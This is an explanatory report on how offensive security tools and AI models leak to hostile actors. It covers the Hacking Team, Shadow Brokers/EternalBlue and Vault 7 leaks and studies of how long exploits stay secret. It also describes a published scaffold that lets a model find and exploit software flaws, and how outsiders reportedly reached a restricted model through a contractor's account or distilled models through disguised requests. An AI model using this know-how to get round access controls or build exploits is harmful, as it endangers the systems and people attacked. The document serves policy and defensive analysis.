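# How Security Tools and Defensive AI Reach Adversaries

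## What leaks, and by what routes

Capability leakage occurs when a tool, the knowledge behind it or access to it passes from its intended users to hostile ones. In computer security, these tools are mostly programs that find or exploit weaknesses in other programs. Intelligence agencies write them to spy on foreign governments, private companies sell them to police forces, and security staff run them against their own networks to see where an intruder could get in. Criminals and rival states have repeatedly obtained them. Probably the best-known case is EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) built for its own operations and strangers published in 2017. By 2026, AI models were also worth taking, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws with little human help.

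### Flaws, exploits and patches

Take an invented clinic whose patients book appointments through a website. The programmer who wrote the booking software set aside room in the computer's memory for a name of a hundred letters, and forgot to check that the name a visitor types will fit. A longer name spills over into the next stretch of memory, where the computer keeps its notes on what to do next. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. (The US standards agency NIST draws the word wider and includes weak procedures and controls.)

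An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability. At the clinic, it would be a short program that enters a "name" too long for the booking form, with the attacker's commands in the part that overflows.

That may not get the attacker very far, because operating systems often confine a web program to a sandbox, an isolated area from which it cannot reach the patient records. The attacker then needs a second flaw to get out of the sandbox, and perhaps a third to gain an administrator's powers. An exploit chain joins several exploits in this way to take over a device. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain against a web browser that used four vulnerabilities. Fixing one flaw is usually enough to break a chain, though the chain's owner may be able to substitute another.

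Suppose now that the attacker tells nobody. The vendor, the company that makes the booking software, cannot fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and such a flaw is called a zero-day. People use this word loosely. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, distinguishes a flaw that becomes public before the vendor knows of it from one that becomes public before a fix exists. The difference hardly matters to the clinic, which cannot install a fix in either case. Here, "zero-day" therefore means any vulnerability that its vendor does not know of or has not yet fixed, or an exploit for one.

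Eventually somebody reports the flaw and the vendor issues a patch, a corrected version of the faulty code. For the booking software, a single line that rejects overlong names would be enough. The patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. It also reveals the flaw, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see which line changed. Carlini and colleagues use the industry term "N-day" for a vulnerability that is known but not yet widely patched.

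A patch can make a stolen exploit worthless even if nobody recovers the stolen copy. But the organisation that lost the exploit is usually not the vendor of the flawed software. The vendor can start work on a patch only when somebody tells it about the flaw or it notices an attack, and an agency that has lost a secret exploit may prefer to keep quiet and go on using its own copy.

### Models, weights and the software around them

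A language model consists of layers of simple processing units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. These learned strengths are the model weights, a long list of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the weights are the closest thing AI has to an exploit's code. Weights cost far more to make than exploit code. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

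Most users never hold the model's weights. They reach it through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. Bengio and colleagues arrange the forms of access on a scale. It starts with a model that nobody outside the company can use, followed by the chat application, the API, and an API through which customers can also train the model further for their own purposes. The scale ends with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, sometimes together with the training data and code. The download is the step that matters for leakage, because the developer can then no longer see what each account asks for, block a request or close the account.

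Some safeguards are part of the model's weights, and others are separate. Refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests, changes the weights, so any copy of them includes it, although Bengio and colleagues note that a holder of the weights can undo it by further training. Filters on requests and answers are separate software, and account monitoring depends on the developer running the service, so a thief who takes only the weights gets neither.

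A model on its own turns input into output and does nothing else. To search a program for flaws it needs scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and act on the results. A model equipped like this is an AI agent. The scaffold that Carlini and colleagues used was surprisingly plain:

1. They put the target program and its source code into a container, a sealed environment with no internet connection.
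2. They had the model rank every file in the program from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold an interesting flaw, and began with the likeliest.
3. They gave each copy of the model a different file, so that hundreds of copies would not all report the same flaw, and asked it in a paragraph of ordinary English to find a vulnerability.
4. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might lie and ran the program to test the guess. It repeated this until it either gave up or produced a report with a demonstration exploit.
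5. A final copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and worth anyone's attention.

Anthropic has published this procedure in full, so anyone with another capable model could follow the same steps. The results would depend on the model.

### The tool, the technique and the access

In the most obvious kind of leak, someone unauthorized gets a copy of the tool itself, such as an exploit's code or a model's weights. The owner still has the original, so they may not notice the leak for months. The new holder can run the tool, alter it and pass it on without asking anyone.

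A technique can leak with the tool or separately. The clinic attacker's chain includes a method for escaping the sandbox, and a reader who understands that method can try it with the next flaw, long after the vendor has fixed this one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026), an analysis of an iPhone exploit kit of that name, contains a real example. Patches had stopped the kit from working against the latest version of the phone's software, but several hostile groups had acquired advanced techniques that they could reuse with new vulnerabilities.

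In an access leak, the tool stays where it is, and an outsider uses it through someone else's login or one that should never have been issued. This is not always the mildest kind of leak, even though the owner can end it by closing the account. An intruder who spends a week asking a model for flaws in the clinic's software leaves with a list of zero-days and still has it after the account is closed.

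### Seven routes out

A tool, a technique or access can reach hostile hands in at least seven ways.

- Outsiders break in and steal. Hackers took data from Mercor, an AI training start-up, that included knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*.
- An insider sells or leaks what the job gives access to. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).
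- Somebody copies a tool seen in use. An exploit has to reach the victim's device in order to work, so a victim or an observer may be able to capture it, and Google Threat Intelligence Group retrieved the whole Coruna kit from live attacks.
- A customer or an exploit broker, a firm or person who buys exploits and resells them, passes the tool on. Coruna turned up first with a surveillance company's customer, then with suspected Russian spies and then with criminals operating from China, which suggested to Google's analysts an active "second hand" market.
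- The owner, or anyone else with a copy, publishes it openly. Developers of open-weight models do so deliberately, and as Bengio and colleagues point out, they cannot recall the weights afterwards, because deleting one download page leaves every other copy in place.
- An outsider uses a stolen or shared account. Members of a private online chat group reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview with the help of one member's access as an Anthropic contractor.
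- A rival trains a model on another model's answers. This is distillation, and it gives the new model some of the old one's abilities without its weights. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing it through millions of requests to American models, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports.

The evidence for these examples is uneven. An indictment and a government advisory are both accusations. The agencies describe distillation as a legitimate technique that developers routinely use on their own models; they object to misused accounts, disguised connections and attempts to get around providers' controls. The account of the chat group comes from Bloomberg by way of Quiroz-Gutierrez, and Anthropic said at the time only that it was investigating. Google's analysts could follow the Coruna kit from one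 user to the next but could not establish how it changed hands, so the resale is their inference. Investigators often face this difficulty because they tend to find a leaked tool where somebody is using it, and it may have had several owners since it leaked.

Routes also combine. The chat group reportedly worked out where to find the model partly from information that others had stolen from Mercor, so a leak of seemingly minor company data helped the group gain access. Publication often comes at the end of such a sequence, and it makes a tool that one thief held available to everyone, including people who could never have stolen it.

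### Why defence and attack share tools

Owners face much of this trouble because defensive tools are also useful for attack. A program that finds flaws will find them for anyone who runs it. If the clinic's security consultant and a burglar run the same scanner on the booking software, both learn that it doesn't check the length of a name. The burglar can then write an exploit for the same flaw that the consultant reports to the vendor.

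Security tools helped attackers well before language models existed. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes, each of which may point to a vulnerability. When fuzzers first came into large-scale use, some people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Carlini and colleagues say that attackers did, but that fuzzers still became a standard part of defence, with projects now running them on widely used free software. They expect language models to become a standard part of defence too in the long run, since developers will be able to remove flaws before they ship the code. In the short run, they think attackers could have the advantage if AI companies release the models carelessly.

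Releasing a model's ability to find flaws while withholding its ability to exploit them would restrict the more worrying skill, but it would also hinder defenders. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that, in Anthropic's internal tests, the model's skill at finding flaws concerned them less than its skill at turning vulnerabilities into the building blocks of exploits and joining these into complete attacks. Defenders can use a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real and to show a busy vendor which repair to make first, which is a good reason for a bug-finding scaffold to require one. The two abilities also developed together. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this work, and the general gains in coding and reasoning that made it better at patching also made it better at exploiting.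 Filters can still refuse some requests for exploits, but Bengio and colleagues write that overly strict ones get in the way of defenders, whose requests often look just like an attacker's.

Attackers and defenders differ more in what they have to do after a flaw is found. An attacker needs one flaw that works on one unpatched machine, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, get the vendor to fix it and see the patch installed on every machine that runs the software. If both get a new flaw-finding tool on the same day, the attacker has the shorter job. If defenders get it some months earlier, they can use that time to patch. This is the case for restricted release, which means giving a model only to vetted users because others could use it to do harm. It also implies that a leak in the first weeks does more damage than the same leak a year later.

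### Four questions for every case

Four questions make it possible to compare an exploit that a spy agency lost in 2016 with an AI account that a contractor shared in 2026, though the two have little in common on the surface.

A leak may expose a tool, a technique, access or some mixture of these, and it may be incomplete. Someone who gets an exploit without instructions, or model weights without the scaffolding, may still have work to do before they can use them.

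The remedy depends on how a tool leaks. Stronger locks on the owner's building won't stop a customer from reselling the tool, and vetting staff won't stop a rival from training its own model on a defensive AI's answers.

The time to hostile use would ideally be counted from the day the tool left its owner to the first attack with it, but both dates are usually uncertain. The interval looks too short if it is counted from the day a leak became public and the theft happened earlier, and it may look too long if it is counted to the first attack that anyone noticed.

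Recovering a digital copy does little to undo a loss, because nobody can show that no other copies exist. In practice, undoing a loss means making the copy useless, as a patch does to an exploit, or shutting the intruder out, as closing an account does. People who have learned a technique will still know it after either step.

Suppose that the clinic's consultant builds the full exploit chain as a test and sells it to a broker in March. The broker resells it, criminals use it to attack other clinics in June, and the vendor issues a patch in July. An insider leaked the tool, along with its method for escaping the sandbox, and resale carried both to criminals, who used them within about three months. The patch partly undoes the loss. The chain fails at every clinic that has installed the patch but still works at the others, and the criminals can try the sandbox method again on the next flaw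 they find.

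## The Hacking Team, NSA and CIA leaks, 2015 to 2017

An intelligence agency that finds a flaw like the one in the clinic's booking software can report it to the vendor or keep it for spying. If the agency keeps it, the clinic stays exposed to anyone else who finds or obtains the same exploit. For several decades the United States handled this problem with an idea called NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Its premise, according to Buchanan's Hoover Institution paper *Nobody But Us*, is that the country tries to block every way of intercepting communications except those so complex, hard or inaccessible that only the United States uses them.

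The problem comes from shared technology. In the Second World War the Germans enciphered messages with Enigma and the Americans used SIGABA, so the Allies could break Enigma without weakening SIGABA. Today a foreign army may run Windows, as much of the US government does. If the NSA leaves a flaw in Windows unfixed so it can spy on that army, US government computers remain vulnerable too.

Buchanan quotes Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, on how the agency decided whether to get a weakness patched. If someone who knew of a weakness in an encryption system would still need four acres of supercomputers to exploit it, Hayden thought that the NSA could assume nobody else was able to, and that it had no ethical or legal duty to get it patched.

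Hayden's example works because nobody can steal four acres of computers. But Buchanan also counts knowledge of a software vulnerability that an adversary is unlikely to find, and that advantage is much easier to lose. Most of the work in an exploit goes into finding the flaw and making the code reliable, and a thief who copies the finished code skips all of it. Even if an agency is right that nobody else would find a flaw, others could still use it by stealing the exploit.

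Buchanan thought the NOBUS era was ending because adversaries were becoming more sophisticated and technology companies had begun to encrypt messages by default. Three leaks between 2015 and 2017 made theft another reason.

### Hacking Team, July 2015

The first leak came from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. *The Italian Connection* (Moran and Koehl, 2015) describes the company as a buyer of zero-days that also produced its own spyware. On 5 July 2015, an unknown hacker announced on Twitter that he had broken into its network, and he published its internal tools and messages.

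Researchers spent the next two weeks going through the 400 gigabytes of files. Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days* (2015) is a running list of what turned up, including three zero-days in Flash Player, Adobe's widely installed browser plug-in for video and animation, and others in Internet Explorer and Windows. The files also held the code of RCSAndroid, a program for spying on Android phones, and an app posing as a news app that could get past Google's app store filters.

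Criminals began using the first Flash exploit almost at once through exploit kits, which are packages that sit on a web page and try a range of exploits against each visitor's browser. The leak came on a Sunday, and according to Vulners, news of the Flash flaw was spreading by Monday afternoon. *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (Patricia, 2015), a post for the security firm F-Secure, reports a rise in Flash exploits from that Monday. Adobe published a warning on Tuesday and a patch on Wednesday, 8 July. Before the patch was out, SecurityWeek reported that three kits (Angler, Neutrino and Nuclear) already carried the exploit. Criminals therefore took at most three days, and possibly only one, to start using it. The programs that the kits installed included Cryptowall, a form of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them.

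Hacking Team had unintentionally made this easy. Its demonstration exploit only opened the computer's calculator, but it came with a long instruction file. Malwarebytes, a security firm quoted by Security Affairs, called the case one of the fastest on record and said the detailed instructions might be why.

The patch helped, though Patricia's figures show attacks starting to fall only about two days after its release. Attacks rose again over the weekend, when the makers of Angler added another Flash exploit from the same files before Adobe had a patch for it. By 13 July, six exploit kits had included the first exploit.

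Moran and Koehl found that several espionage groups, which they believed to be in China, also used two of the Flash exploits. The groups seemed to share at least two ready-made packages for producing attacks, which an unknown party had built from the leaked code. Moran and Koehl call such a party a "digital quartermaster" because it equips many operators, who then need little skill of their own.

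The date of first use is less certain than these reports suggest. Trend Micro also tied a Hacking Team Flash exploit to attacks in Korea and Japan on 1 July, four days before the leak. The attackers may have been Hacking Team customers, or they may have got the exploit from another source.

Hacking Team could not undo the loss, but Adobe and Microsoft reduced the harm by patching the flaws. Trend Micro called RCSAndroid one of the most professionally developed Android spying programs ever exposed and warned that criminals could adapt it. A patch can block one way of installing such a program, but anyone who has the code can try another.

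### The Shadow Brokers, August 2016 to 2017

The second leak exposed the NSA's hacking tools. On 13 August 2016 a new Twitter account named Shadow Brokers announced an auction of tools from the "Equation Group". Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, had given that name to the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO). The Shadow Brokers posted a free sample, which was genuine. Fortune (2016) reported that Cisco, Fortinet, Juniper and the Chinese firm Topsec rushed to patch their network equipment and firewalls in response.

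The auction was hardly a serious attempt to sell anything. Sophos (2016) pointed out that bidders could not find out what they were buying, that the group would keep the losing bidders' money, and that there was no closing date. The group promised to publish more data for everybody if the bids reached a million bitcoin, which *Equation* (2016), an analysis by the security firm Symantec, valued at $576.3 million. By October the group had declared the auction over with "no winners", as IBTimes UK's *Shadow Brokers cancel auction of alleged stolen NSA cyberweapons* reported. It then asked the public to contribute a total of 10,000 bitcoin, which SiliconANGLE's *The Shadow Brokers is now crowdfunding release of NSA hacking tools* (2016) valued at $6.38 million.

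The failed auction, which some observers took as a joke, was bad news for anyone who ran Windows, because a secret buyer would have had a reason to keep the tools from others. Without a buyer, the group gave them away. In January 2017, according to Russo, it published screenshots showing that it had the NSA's Windows toolkit, including EternalBlue. On 14 April it published the tools themselves. It then offered a monthly subscription to further leaks, and in October it was advertising a price cut.

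The April files contained exploits for eight Windows vulnerabilities. In an entry in *Entries Tagged "NSA"*, an archive of his posts, the security writer Bruce Schneier presumes from the dates on the documents that somebody took the data in 2012 or 2013. Microsoft had patched three of the vulnerabilities before then, and it patched a fourth in 2014 after someone found it in use. It patched the other four, including EternalBlue, only after the NSA told it about them in early 2017. If Schneier is right about the date, whoever took the data had working exploits for those four flaws for about four years before a patch existed.

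### How the files left the NSA

Nobody has proved how the Shadow Brokers got the files. The main explanations are a mistake during an operation, a leak by an insider, and theft from a home computer.

Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016) cites four people with knowledge of the investigation, who said that an NSA employee or contractor had left the tools on a remote computer during an operation about three years earlier, and that Russian hackers had found them there. The person soon admitted the error, but the NSA did not warn the makers of the vulnerable equipment. It set its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools, saw no foreign spies or criminals using them against American or allied targets, and did not feel obliged to warn the manufacturers immediately. Investigators had not ruled out that the person exposed the tools on purpose.

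This account fits the first sample better than the later releases. *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*, a New York Times report published in the Star-Advertiser in November 2017, notes that the group also had slide presentations and other files that no hacker needs during an operation. Such files are unlikely to have been on a machine the NSA was using to launch attacks.

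The same report gives the case for an insider. The Shadow Brokers had three complete toolkits, which someone might have copied to a thumb drive and carried out of the building. They also knew details of secret operations carried out by Jake Williams, a former TAO member who had criticised the group on his company's blog. Williams concluded that the writer was either a well-placed insider or someone who had stolen a great deal of operational data, so this does not settle the question. Other files seemed to come from different times, which would fit several thefts.

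Two men certainly took NSA files home. One was Nghia Hoang Pho, a TAO developer, who took files from 2010 to March 2015 and was sentenced to 66 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention*. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018) adds that an intruder got into his computer on 4 October 2014, after he installed what looked like a pirated copy of Microsoft Office. Krebs (2017) wrote that US intelligence officials reportedly believed hackers working for the Russian government took the data. Packet Storm's *NSA Employee Gets 66 Months After Bringing Home Hacking Tools* describes his tools as a likely part of the Shadow Brokers' material. The Justice Department's announcement mentions neither Russia nor the Shadow Brokers.

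The other man, the contractor Harold Martin, hoarded secret documents in his house and car for about twenty years. His collection included much of what the Shadow Brokers had, which made him an obvious suspect. But the group kept posting after the FBI arrested him in 2016, and officials did not believe he had deliberately supplied the material, though they considered whether thieves had targeted him. He received a nine-year sentence for keeping the files, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) reports that officials never found proof he had shared anything.

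Another possibility is that somebody broke into the NSA directly. Reuters' sources said in 2016 that investigators had discounted this, but a year later some TAO hackers still thought it feasible, since they had done the same to other countries.

The guilty pleas establish what Pho and Martin took home. No one has proved that the Shadow Brokers got the tools from either man's files or through the operative's mistake, or that there was another insider. Officials mainly suspected Russia, partly because the group published the tools, whereas a criminal would have sold them quickly. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it is far from proof.

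The NSA did not know how its tools had leaked, so it gave staff lie-detector tests and suspended some of them, and experienced people left. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, said of such leaks that "you essentially have to start over." In late 2017 the NSA was still replacing much of its arsenal, so it could mount fewer new operations.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue exploits a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files over a network. An attacker who can reach this service on an unpatched machine can run code on it without the user clicking on anything. Trend Micro's *Malware Using Exploits from Shadow Brokers Leak Reportedly in the Wild* (2017) explains that the toolkit used EternalBlue to install a second leaked tool, DoublePulsar. This is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets the attacker return and load whatever else they want.

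An exploit of this kind works without any action by the victim, so it can spread a worm, a program that copies itself from one infected machine to the next. The attackers behind WannaCry combined a modified EternalBlue with ransomware. NotPetya struck six weeks later. It looked like an existing ransomware called Petya, and early commentary often used that name.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch | Days since the leak |
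| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the patch | 0 | |
| 14 April | Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 | 0 |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 | 28 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 | 74 |

Attackers were using the leaked tools before WannaCry, within about two weeks of the leak. By late April, internet scans had found DoublePulsar on more than 40,000 exposed machines. Some early claims of attacks using the tools were false. The developer of the AES-NI ransomware claimed to be using EternalBlue, but researchers thought he was more likely getting in through poorly secured remote logins.

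The patch came out before the leak because the NSA had warned Microsoft. According to Wikipedia, the agency gave the warning after learning that EternalBlue might have been stolen, and Microsoft postponed its regular February patches before releasing this one in March. When the Shadow Brokers published the code, every version of Windows that Microsoft still supported had a fix, and a machine that installed updates automatically was probably safe. If the group had published the code in January, when it posted the screenshots, there would have been no patch.

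But Microsoft's customers did not know why this patch mattered more than others. According to a Washington Post report relayed by Malware News, the NSA officials who warned Microsoft failed to tell the public how severe the flaw was. A public warning would have pointed attackers to the flaw and come close to admitting whose tool it was. The March patch also left out older systems such as Windows XP, and Microsoft took extra steps for those users only once WannaCry was spreading.

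The attack began at 07:44 UTC on Friday, 12 May, and ended at 15:03, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. WannaCry had a built-in kill switch, a check for a particular web address. When the researcher Marcus Hutchins registered that address, WannaCry stopped locking computers. Neither the NSA nor Microsoft was involved. The outbreak would have been worse if it had continued through the night.

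Counts of computers infected by WannaCry vary. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's National Audit Office, gives more than 200,000 in at least 100 countries. *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (Johnson, 2017) gives 200,000 to 300,000 in at least 150 countries.

Estimates of WannaCry's cost are much further apart. Johnson reports an estimate of more than $1 billion for the first four days, from the chief executive of a security training firm who was thinking mainly of downtime at large organisations. CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017) reports that the risk-modelling firm Cyence put potential costs at $4 billion, while other groups expected hundreds of millions. By July, Reuters (2017) was reporting $8 billion. These figures come from models and informed guesses, not from adding up victims' actual costs. They support little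 more than the claim that WannaCry cost between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars.

The best records of WannaCry's effects come from England's National Health Service (NHS). The National Audit Office found disruption at at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts. WannaCry locked devices at 34 of them, and the other 46 were disrupted for other reasons, such as shutting down their email as a precaution. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices. Emergency departments at five hospitals had to send patients elsewhere.

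Even here, much of the reported damage is an estimate. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments, then used the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494, so almost two-thirds of the total is inferred. Nobody collected figures for cancelled appointments with family doctors.

The health department later put the cost of the attack at £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost output and £73 million in IT costs (Digital Health, 2018). The estimate assumed that the attack had disrupted 1% of all NHS services, according to Imperial College London's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions*. Researchers at Imperial later measured actual changes in hospital activity, but had to leave out family doctors for lack of data.

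NotPetya struck on 27 June, 105 days after the patch was released and weeks after WannaCry became front-page news. It began in Ukraine and seems to have been meant more to destroy data than to earn ransoms. It wiped the data of tens of thousands of employees at Mondelez, the maker of Oreo cookies. FedEx reported that an attack on a European subsidiary had cost it $300 million.

NotPetya hit so many organisations, even after so much warning, partly because it had a second way to spread. It collected login details from each infected computer and used them to log in to others. The patch for EternalBlue couldn't stop a login with a valid password, so one unpatched machine could be enough to bring down a network of patched ones.

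### Vault 7, March 2017

The third leak, at the CIA, has the best account of how an owner lost its tools, because the agency investigated itself and part of its report became public. On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (October 2017) calls the leak the largest data loss in the agency's history. Prosecutors later used a redacted excerpt in court, and Senator Ron Wyden obtained it from the Justice Department and published it in 2020, as his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* explains.

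The task force concluded that a CIA employee had stolen the data in spring 2016 from the network on which the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence developed its tools. The security failures it found there were basic:

- Users shared administrator passwords.
- The network had no monitoring of what users did, and its servers kept no robust record of activity.
- Nothing effective stopped people from copying files to removable drives.
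- Most of the sensitive tools sat together, where a user working on one could reach others, and old data stayed available indefinitely.

The system complied with every CIA requirement of the time. The agency had stricter rules for its ordinary office network but let the teams that ran operational systems largely police themselves. Those teams wanted speed, and the task force thought the teams had put creativity and collaboration ahead of security over the years.

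Without monitoring, the CIA could not work out what it had lost. The task force estimated the volume at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The agency did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force admitted that if the employee had given the files to a foreign state, the CIA might still not have known. The public knows about Vault 7 and the Shadow Brokers because somebody chose to publish, whereas a thief who wanted to use the tools quietly would have kept the theft secret.

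Vault 7 seems to have done less harm to outsiders than EternalBlue did. By October 2017, WikiLeaks had published descriptions of 35 tools, with user guides but only limited source code. Another hacker could learn techniques from these but would still have to build most of the tools. The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the folder of finished versions. That folder was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. WikiLeaks had also kept releasing older material when newer versions would have been easier to use.

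In 2018 federal authorities identified Joshua Schulte, a former CIA employee, as the suspect. TechRadar's *The WikiLeaks breach might just have done the CIA a favor* reports that his first jury could not agree on the most serious charges. A second jury convicted him in July 2022, and in February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes. This is the only one of the three leaks in which a court has established who took the files.

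### Did the leak cause the damage?

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he compared the loss of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted an international agreement, a "Digital Geneva Convention", requiring governments to report vulnerabilities to vendors rather than hoard, sell or exploit them. He also conceded that many computers were still unpatched two months after the fix was released, and that customers cannot protect themselves unless they update.

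Rick Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director until April 2017, gave the officials' side in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* (Ledgett, 2017). He wrote that the agency had historically disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it found. Disclosing the rest, he argued, would be unilateral disarmament, because neither allies nor adversaries would do the same. It would also give up tools that protected troops and exposed terrorist plots. In his view, WannaCry and NotPetya hit networks whose owners had not patched or updated them, and the attackers would probably have found other tools if the NSA's had not existed. In his version of Smith's missile analogy, the software industry made the warhead, the customers who did not patch made the motor, and the ransomware was the guidance system.

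Both men had a stake in the answer, because Microsoft had written the flawed code and Ledgett had helped run the agency that lost the exploit.

Ledgett is right that patching would have prevented most of WannaCry. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had unpatched or unsupported systems, and the health service's IT body had sent critical alerts in March and April. It had inspected 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for 59 days. Ledgett's example of the problem was Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting. Properly managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched devices.

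Not every delay was negligent, though, because hospitals run around the clock and an update can break the software that operates medical equipment. Ledgett himself lists operational risk among the reasons WannaCry hit the NHS so hard. An agency that keeps a Windows exploit can expect some hospitals to be slow to install any patch.

The argument from the patch also leaves out why the patch existed. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw because it feared that somebody had stolen the exploit. Without the theft, the NSA would presumably have kept the flaw secret, and the hospitals would have had no patch to install.

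The WannaCry attackers probably would not have done as well without the leak. They could have worked out the flaw from the patch and built their own exploit, but no worm appeared in the 31 days between the patch and the Shadow Brokers' release. WannaCry appeared 28 days after the finished code became public. One case can't prove that the leak made the difference, but criminals also moved quickly after the Hacking Team leak gave them working code and instructions, and exploit kits carried its Flash exploit within three days. The WannaCry attackers also seem to have had few alternatives. Ledgett called their ransomware poorly executed, and IBTimes UK's *After WannaCry, experts fear the worst is yet to come* (2017) quotes Rik Ferguson, an adviser to Europol, who described it as relatively amateur malware with a state's exploits attached.

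NotPetya supports Ledgett's argument better. He attributes its main damage to stolen login details, and its makers were apparently skilled and determined enough to do serious harm without EternalBlue. Public evidence does not show how many victims it reached through the exploit alone.

The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agency kept the most valuable flaws for its own hackers, including the one EternalBlue exploited. (Schneier, in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, gives 91%, from the NSA's director at the time.) A flaw that works reliably on many machines is more valuable to a spy and also more dangerous to everyone else.

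WannaCry probably needed both the leak and the unpatched machines. The leak gave mediocre criminals an exploit they are unlikely to have built themselves, and slow patching determined how far they got with it. The NSA's earlier silence also contributed. If it had reported the flaw in 2013, the patch would have been years old by May 2017 and far fewer machines would have lacked it. This doesn't show that the agency should disclose every flaw, because the government's rules for such decisions also consider the intelligence that would be lost, which is secret and which outsiders therefore cannot weigh. But "nobody but us" was a poor description of an exploit that someone outside the agency had probably held since about 2013. A Chinese espionage group was also using some of the NSA's other tools before the leak.

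An agency that keeps exploits can still prepare for a leak. The CIA task force criticised the agency's hackers for building cyber weapons without preparing "mitigation packages" in case those tools became public. For EternalBlue, such a package might have been a report ready to send to Microsoft. The NSA could have sent it when the Shadow Brokers made their first announcement, seven months before Microsoft released its patch.

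## How long secret exploits last, and when to disclose them, 2017 to 2021

The NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret, betting that nobody else would find it while the exploit was still useful. Officials had to rely largely on judgement for such decisions, because no public study had used real data on secret exploits. Two studies in 2017 tried to provide the missing figures.

### How long exploits live

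*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report for the US research institute RAND, draws on records of 207 exploits from a group of exploit developers given the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of BUSBY's researchers had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so its stock is a reasonable stand-in for an intelligence agency's. The records cover 2002 to 2016 and omit 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

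An exploit counted as alive while its flaw was unknown to the public, and as dead once an outsider had found the flaw and disclosed it. Ablon and Bogart estimated lifetimes from the 127 exploits that were clearly alive or dead and had a known starting date. By the end of the study, 63 of these had died. An average of those 63 lifetimes would be too short because it would leave out the survivors, so Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial.

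The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years, and the median was about five years. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

An agency would like to know in advance which exploits will last. Ablon and Bogart compared types of flaw, operating systems, open and closed source code, and classes of exploit, and found no significant differences among them. So few of the exploits had died that they could have missed a real difference.

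They also estimated how often outsiders find a flaw that somebody already holds. If the owner of a stockpile removed dead exploits once a year, a median of 5.76% of the stockpile would have died between removals. The figure was 0.87% with removals every 90 days, and 40% with none in 14 years. A rediscovery rate therefore means little without a time period.

### A higher estimate

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked for flaws that two separate parties had reported to the same vendor. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, is a famous example. It had been in the code for years when a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other. The study covered four pieces of software and, except in OpenSSL, included only flaws of high or critical severity.

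| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

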